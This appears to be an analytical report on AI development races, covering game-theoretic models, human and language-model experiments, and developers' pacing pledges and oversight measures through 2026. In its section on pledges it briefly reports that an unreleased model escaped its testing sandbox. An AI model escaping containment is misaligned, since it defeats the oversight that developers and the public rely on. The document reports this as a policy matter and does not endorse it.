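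If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race eventually ends, provided that the hazard comes to outweigh the proportional gain in profit from going further against an equally advanced rival. At that point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. In one example, two firms compete for shares of a prize and the hazard grows over time. With one set of values from the paper (growth of the prize 0.3, sensitivity to relative position 1, initial hazard 0.2 and hazard growth 0.4), a firm whose rival stayed at the starting level would stop at a technology level of about 1.9. When both firms compete, they can reach about 3.5.

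The next version adds a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, with disaster certain, because a firm that stops alone loses ground and remains exposed to the risk until its rival finds out. With a shorter delay, both firms are certain to stop eventually, but each would like to stop second and may wait for confirmation from the other.

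*Racing to Ruin* also allows that a rival may be a type that never stops. In one case it considers, each rational firm would stop immediately if the other did. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

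When trust between firms is intermediate, greater transparency can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops first. Even faster detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop immediately.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The model of two countries by Abraham and colleagues also separates a case in which cheating pays from one in which the countries mainly need assurance. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of reaching AGI first falls from 50 percent to x. Accelerating alone pays when

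(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost of riskier AGI.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and x is 0.3. The left side is then 12. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 15, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so they face a coordination problem.

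If the cost were 10 for one country and 15 for the other, the first would accelerate. In this model, one country's acceleration alone creates the full risk, so the second would then face its cost of 15 whatever it did. It would accelerate too, to improve its chance of coming first. The country with less to lose from the added risk thus leads the more cautious one to accelerate. If a second accelerating country added further risk, the cautious country might hold back.

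In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence is a coordination problem of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept for the sake of argument that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that losing control of a technology that powerful would be disastrous, that rivals might go to war to stop its completion, and that it could let a few people overturn their own country's democracy.

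In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This takes the second number in each mixed cell of their table as the first state's payoff. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

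10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 1/9.

It therefore needs only about 11 percent confidence in its rival. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

A state with a smaller breakdown loss would need much more reassurance. If it got 7 from mutual racing and 9 from racing alone, it would hold back only if p were at least 7/8. The argument is therefore strongest when both states expect a race to be ruinous and each knows the other does too.

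They doubt that states could solve the problem with a commitment device, such as a public statement that would damage a government's reputation if it broke its word. The penalty would have to match the stakes, and they think no realistic penalty could when a state believes its survival is at risk. They propose verification instead, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each state see whether the other is holding back.

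This objection applies to a promise to hold back even if the rival races. A pledge to hold back only if the rival does doesn't need such a large penalty in a trust dilemma, because each state already prefers to hold back when the other does. The difficulty is convincing each state that the other has this preference too.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this belief can fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. It will then build one despite the danger. To prevent this, an agreement would have to lower its estimate of the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

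Verification can also reveal a state's secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable because the largest data centres are visible from outside and separate from most civilian uses of AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states, one of which is the frontrunner. Each either pauses completely or races at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything. A frontrunner that is certain what capability superintelligence requires may be confident enough of winning to race. When this is uncertain, neither state is sure of winning, so being ahead is a weaker reason to race.

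### When one firm gains by committing to slower work

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the same choice between speed and safety as Armstrong and his co-authors, but add market structure. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

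According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers behind the model work, a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to safer, slower development. Its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all the firms may end up better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, by contrast, the leader loses by slowing down because its rival races regardless.

The model also identifies a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm's loss from breakdown can therefore be very large without making it any more willing to leave the race on its own.

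More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. In that case, a limit on computing power could reduce safety.

### Pledges with sanctions

A developer might accept a penalty for breaking its word even if it would oppose a rule that applied to everyone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) compare these two arrangements in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers compete in pairs for a large prize. Safety precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but a developer that skips them may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Only that developer bears the loss, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the disaster is shared.

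If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, and there are no sanctions, the chance of disaster determines the outcome:

- Below about 33 percent, the developers are better off working unsafely, and they do.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads.
- Above 78 percent, they work safely without any sanctions.

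These limits come from the formulas 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe work. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy those that have done better, rather than calculate their best strategy.

Punishing all unsafe work can help in the middle range, but it also discourages risk-taking in the low range, where the developers benefit from it. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair make a mutual pledge to work safely. Only a developer that pledges and then works unsafely is punished. Developers that refuse to pledge may work unsafely without penalty, but a developer willing to pledge will also work unsafely against them.

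This arrangement preserves risk-taking when danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge if the partner does too, and punish a partner that breaks it. Safe work is then more common than under punishment alone. An outside institution that punishes broken pledges achieves similar results.

Punishment slows the cheater, but it may also slow the developer that imposes it. In one case, it cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher pulls ahead. If it instead cuts both speeds by 1, the punisher stops while the cheater continues at 0.5. Some developers then pledge falsely, and Han and colleagues stress the need for an effective way to punish them.

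The developers in this model have identical payoffs, so it can't be used to predict what happens when one has less to fear from punishment. It also counts only the benefits to the developers. At these speeds, they may accept a 30 percent chance of disaster that people who bore some of the harm would hardly accept. Strategies in the model spread by imitation over many races, which fits routine product launches better than a single race to a dangerous technology.

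### Which losses are private?

None of these models fully combines unequal losses from breakdown with private information about those losses. The table shows how the developers can differ and what they may not know about each other.

| Model | How developers can differ | What may be hidden from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Capability | Capability, in two of three versions |
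| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Capability | Capability |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Profits and current lead | Recent progress, until deployment |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Willingness ever to stop | Whether the firm has stopped or ever would |
| Abraham and colleagues | Not at all | Only its current choice |
| Katzke and Futerman | Not at all, in their illustration | Whether it is holding back |
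| Han and colleagues | Strategy | Whether it will keep its pledge |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues trace the danger to the number of firms and their resources, and not to private information about losses.

Hidden capability comes closest to a privately known breakdown payoff, since a more capable developer expects to do better in a race. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, they found that making capabilities public usually reduces the risk of disaster, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. In such a race, a developer that learns it is close to winning may have more reason to cut corners.

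A rival that would never stop, as in *Racing to Ruin*, behaves like a developer with nothing to lose from breakdown. But a firm may also doubt that a perfectly rational rival would stop. At a hazard of 0.6, A would pace with B if B's β were 1, but B would race if its β were 0.4. A may not know which β B has.

If A could see B's progress at once, this uncertainty would hardly matter. A could start pacing and switch to racing as soon as B did. With a lag, A would fall behind before it discovered its mistake, and B would keep the lead. Adding this uncertainty to Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the same numbers as before, gives the following results:

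| Detection lag | Confidence A needs that B will pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance is enough |
| 0.02 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 74% |
| 0.08 | 96% |

All these lags are shorter than the limit of about 0.09 at which pacing would fail even if A were certain that B's β was 1. Better monitoring would therefore help A by reducing a reliable B's temptation to cheat and by letting A begin pacing without first finding out how much B would lose from a race.

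## Experiments with unequal stakes

In the models so far, A and B work out what they would lose in a breakdown and act accordingly. Experimenters can assign such losses to real people and watch what they do. Most of these experiments concern bargaining or climate policy, but two studies from 2026 put people and AI models in a race between technology companies.

### Dividing a known sum

In their 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues tested the outside option principle against the older method of treating an outside option as a breakdown payoff, and the principle performed well in comparison.

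*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options, discount factors, the chance of termination and who moved first in one design. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

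Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects bargain with changing opponents over a known sum. The experimenters drew unequal breakdown payoffs at random and showed them to both sides. In theory, raising either side's breakdown payoff by 1 should raise the amount that side gets in an agreement by 0.5. The subjects responded only about half as much.

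If A and B behaved like these subjects, B would get about 11.25 of the 20 instead of 12.5, and A would pay 1.25 per period instead of 2.5. Their agreement would be easier to keep, because A is willing to honour payments of up to 2.

The weak response appeared in early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes did not remove it. It appeared whether subjects each made a single demand or could negotiate freely. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion cannot explain it in standard models, but that a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can.

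In a later experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made subjects earn their breakdown payoffs by doing a repetitive task. In about a quarter of cases, one side's breakdown payoff was more than half the sum to be divided, so that side would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split. Subjects responded least to their bargaining positions when each made a single demand and an equal split was acceptable to both. They responded more when they could negotiate freely or when one side would have lost from an equal split. The response came close to the theory's prediction only when both conditions held.

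One reason may be that a single demand is risky. If the two demands together exceed the sum being divided, both sides get only their breakdown payoffs. Half is an easy guess at what the other side will accept. In free negotiation, they can correct a bad guess.

In the running example, B's breakdown payoff of 7 is less than half of 20, so B might not get the full advantage the theory predicts. If that payoff rose to 11, an equal split would leave B worse off than breakdown, and the theory's prediction of 14.5 for B would become more plausible. A developer might therefore gain more than the theory predicts by improving its breakdown payoff just enough to rule out an equal split.

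Equal splits also attract people for other reasons. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2001 experiment by Werner Güth and co-authors in which a proposer could demand either 85 percent of a sum or a fixed alternative. Proposers demanded 85 percent less often when the alternative was 50 percent than when it was 45 or 55. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, pairs who bargained face to face often split the money equally, even though one of them could have had about 80 percent without an agreement.

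Hoffman and Spitzer later found that subjects exploited a strong position when they felt they had earned it and the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable. Company managers may feel that their duty to shareholders already gives them this permission, so they may bargain harder than laboratory subjects. The two experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich also made every agreement binding, so they can help predict what terms A and B would sign, but not whether either would keep them.

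### Groups that share a risk of loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment in which a group has to pay to avoid a shared loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), groups of six students played ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they faced a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it.

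A student who paid €2 in every round kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each could expect €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest, so the expected loss from breakdown was €16, zero and minus €16 respectively. Five of ten groups reached the target at the highest risk, one of ten at the middle risk and none at the lowest. Larger losses encouraged cooperation, but half the groups failed even when all their members had much to lose, because each member preferred that the others pay.

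Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues introduced unequal wealth in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011). They fixed the payments in the first three rounds, which left half the members of each unequal group with €40 and the other half with €28. Everyone in the equal groups had €34 left. Each group had paid €36 into its account by then, and the risk of loss was 50 percent.

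The groups still needed €84, or €14 per person. In an unequal group, if everyone paid €14, the poor members would end up with €14 each, the same as they could expect if they paid nothing more and the group failed. The rich would each end up with €6 more than they could expect if the group failed. If the rich instead paid €17 and the poor €11, everyone would gain €3, as in an equal group. Inequality therefore didn't change the total gain from cooperation, but the members had to agree on who should pay more.

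Two of ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of ten equal groups. When members could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, six unequal groups and seven equal ones succeeded. With only ten groups of each kind, differences of this size could be due to chance, but the results are still encouraging for voluntary pledges. Unlike claims about one's own breakdown payoff, these announcements could help people who wanted to reach the same target coordinate their payments.

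Participants can also differ in both wealth and exposure to the loss. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West found in *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game* (2013) that groups were especially likely to fail when their poorer members also faced the greater risk. Those members had the strongest reason to pay but the least money, and the richer members, who could afford to pay more, had less reason to do so. A and B have a similar problem, because A fears a breakdown most but cannot prevent one without B's restraint.

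These students played for a few tens of euros at most, and holding back money did not help one member overtake another. A developer that breaks a safety agreement may take its rival's customers, so it could be much more tempted to cheat.

### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, a co-author of the earlier model of pledges with sanctions, tested a race directly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The 340 who finished were not a student sample, and their average age was about 28. They played in pairs, each representing a company, under these rules:

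- In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- Each earns 1 point for the round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
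- The company in front at the end wins 100 points. If they are level, each gets 50.
- A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. A company that finishes behind never suffers a setback.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair's group. The table shows what a company would earn on average if both made the same choice in every round, or if one always chose Unsafe and the other always chose Safe.

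| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The companies lose nothing by racing together when the risk is 10 percent, but they lose a great deal when it is 60 or 90 percent. At those higher risks, even racing alone throughout is worse than mutual safety. The temptation is to race just once, because in a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single unsafe choice wins the prize and is worth about 99 points on average, even at the highest risk. A rival that responds can catch up only if the race continues long enough.

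People chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. From the second round onwards, they did so 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent condition later. They also could not predict unsafe choices from how much risk a person had accepted in a separate gamble.

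The opponent's last choice mattered more. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who respond this way are in effect following a conditional pledge, but the same habit can keep a race going once either side has started it.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one of the two fullest models, after both players had chosen Safe, a player one step further behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's first choice, the result was not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates were in the opposite direction, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to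 choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect.

A player far behind nevertheless has a good reason to choose Unsafe in this game. A player who can no longer win gains 1.4 points from each unsafe choice and cannot suffer a setback. A player certain to win a nine-round race gains the same 1.4 points from one more unsafe choice but loses about 11 on average when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Trailing players therefore have less to lose from taking risks, which could explain their unsafe play even if they have no special fear of losing.

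Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people copy strategies that earn more. If people copy successful strategies reliably, the model predicts a sharp change, from almost entirely unsafe play at the two lower risks to mostly safe play at 90 percent risk. The change in the data was much smaller, and fitting it required far noisier imitation. At the fitted setting, a person who compared their strategy with one that earned 50 points more would switch only about 62 percent of the time.

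The stakes were modest, since 100 points were worth £2. The setback also affected only the company that took the risks, whereas outside the experiment A's haste might cause a disaster that hurts B. The players could not exchange promises, post bonds or pay each other to hold back. Most importantly for unequal losses, both players in a pair always faced the same maximum risk. A more direct test would give one player a maximum risk of 10 percent and the other 90 percent. If both raced, the first would earn slightly more than if both played safe, while the second would lose almost everything.

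### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models each play the game against a copy of itself. They were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Sonnet 22 percent, Opus 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

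The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table compares the human players with the five models for which Pham and colleagues list separate rates. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
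| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still chose it more than half the time at 90 percent. The two OpenAI models' choices hardly changed with the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Those choices match what would give a pair the highest payoff, since two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both play safe at 10 percent, and far worse at 90 percent. Because Opus was playing against itself, this does not show that it would hold back against a more aggressive opponent.

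GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but for different reasons. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's choices to find what best predicted the next one. The opponent's last choice carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Sonnet came closest to the human pattern, at 51 percent. A developer's promise to hold back only while its rival does would therefore mean little if the developer left the decision to a model that mostly ignored the rival's choices.

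Individual people also varied more than copies of a model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found human examples of every one, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns, all mostly safe. Nearly all the games played by the two Claude models followed two patterns that began with both sides choosing Safe.

It is uncertain how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the results may not apply to the seven. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

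Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. At least for GPT-5-nano, this looks like the effect of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han reported in people.

But the pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when in the lead and 50 percent when in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies already inclined to take risks end up in front. An experimenter would have to assign the lead at random to isolate how being ahead affects a company's choices.

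The description of the executive affected choices much more than position did. Across the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's willingness to take risks in the separate gamble had almost no relation to how they played. The gamble is not equivalent to the description, because it measured a person's existing attitude, while the description told the model how to behave. A rival trying to predict such a model would therefore need to know its instructions as well as its payoffs.

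## The pledges AI developers have made

For each of the main pledges up to December 2026, the table briefly states what the developer promised, who would notice a breach, what the developer would lose from one, and what would release it from the promise. The entries on losses are mostly inference, because pledges don't set out payoffs and developers seldom name a penalty.

| Pledge | Who could notice a breach | What a breach would cost | What releases the developer |
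|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly its own staff | Reputation | Regulation of the same issues |
| Company safety frameworks | Its own staff and any outside testers | Reputation | A revision, or in some cases a less careful rival |
| Anthropic's offer of June 2026 | Nobody until it takes effect | Reputation | A single rival that refuses |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | The evaluators | Reputation | Its own decision |
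| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor, the board and the government | The administration's goodwill | Its own decision |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Its own staff, perhaps evaluators | Reputation, and legal liability if it misled investors | Its own judgement that safety has improved enough |
| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | Unclear until it sets thresholds | Reputation | Growing confidence in safety measures |

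### Early commitments and their exits

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

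Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these pledges "if-then commitments". He concedes that they are often vague and poorly justified, but he thinks companies in a fast-moving field learn more by publishing a rough version and improving it. He may well be right, but the freedom to revise a pledge also makes it easier to revoke, because a company can present a retreat as an improvement.

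The idea of a joint slowdown dates from the same period. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported on a note in which OpenAI's leaders suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the company as "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI, but a rival could hardly tell if that stopped being true.

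Some companies' frameworks allow them to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, but in the April 2025 version OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If several developers have such a clause, a release by the least careful one can loosen the others' obligations.

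Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold. The narrower promise is probably easier to believe than the old one, since few rivals can have expected Anthropic to stay paused while they overtook it.

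### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of the company dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. The offer does have that weakness, but it could still help companies that all prefer joint restraint, much as non-binding announcements seemed to help groups in the climate experiments.

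OpenAI unilaterally slowed its AI training in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the slowdown came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when PYMNTS published *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The pause is only weak evidence that a developer would hold back to keep an agreement, because OpenAI had its own reasons to repair its test environments before continuing.

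In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary safety pause with his staff. As Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, recounts, he wanted rival developers to take part. Amodei published his first essay on pacing at about the same time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work.
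- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic undertook only the first of these alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three of Anthropic's main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

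No developer specified a pace. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Altman also distinguished it from stopping in a statement covered by Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. As one concrete practice, Altman said that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. He said that older company frameworks focused on releasing finished models, but that the danger now also arises during development.

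AI developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a *Washington Post* report that raised doubts about the September promises because of the continued releases. None of these releases was a breach, since no company had promised to release fewer models, and the September endorsements were too vague for anyone to clearly break.

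### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work in a developer's offices with nearly the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have badges and company laptops, and that Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same.

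Anthropic promised unconditionally to give outside evaluators access, perhaps because a developer can keep this promise without slowing down. A developer that lets evaluators in while its rivals don't gives up some secrecy, but it risks much less than one that slows down alone. The promise is also unusually easy to check, because evaluators would know at once if they lost their access.

A review by METR shows some of what such access can reveal. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

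Rivals therefore learned an estimate but could not check its basis. Evaluators with access to a developer can help the other parties to a pacing agreement find out sooner that the developer has sped up, but only if they are allowed to warn those parties quickly. The developer could reasonably object to sharing the details that would make such a warning convincing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December, and The Standard carried a Reuters report on the dates they set:

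- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for these controls.
- Also by 31 January, each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

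These pledges are firmer than the September endorsements because outsiders can see whether a company has announced a process or named an auditor by a set date. They apply to Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as the two companies that had already promised to admit evaluators. But none of the deadlines limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so a company could meet them all and still race.

It is uncertain what a company would lose by missing a deadline. The administration could withhold contracts or favours, which would presumably worry a company that sells a lot to the government. Anthropic already has less government business to lose. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that President Trump directed federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully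 autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a national security risk.

### Two statements on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was also holding back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular security incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

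The second step concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research intended to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to give researchers time to study the new model before it influences the next one. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a legal limit.

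Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. These changes attracted less attention than the delay but may be harder to undo, since a company could not easily hide from its staff that it had sent a hundred researchers back to their old jobs.

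OpenAI published its own statement the same day, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the statement's two principles. The first is that AI systems' intelligence relative to people should be limited, though the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

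They proposed to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish OpenAI's progress on it. That could help rivals see when OpenAI was speeding up. It would work only if developers measured perplexity the same way and on the same kind of text, because results depend heavily on both.

So far, though, the statement commits OpenAI to little that anyone could check. As Tech Trenches objects, it contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of a leading AI company should worry about the pace as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman had a partial answer, which was that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers followed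 comparable standards. They said the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and they want shared standards so that caution doesn't make a developer fall behind.

### What Anthropic stands to lose

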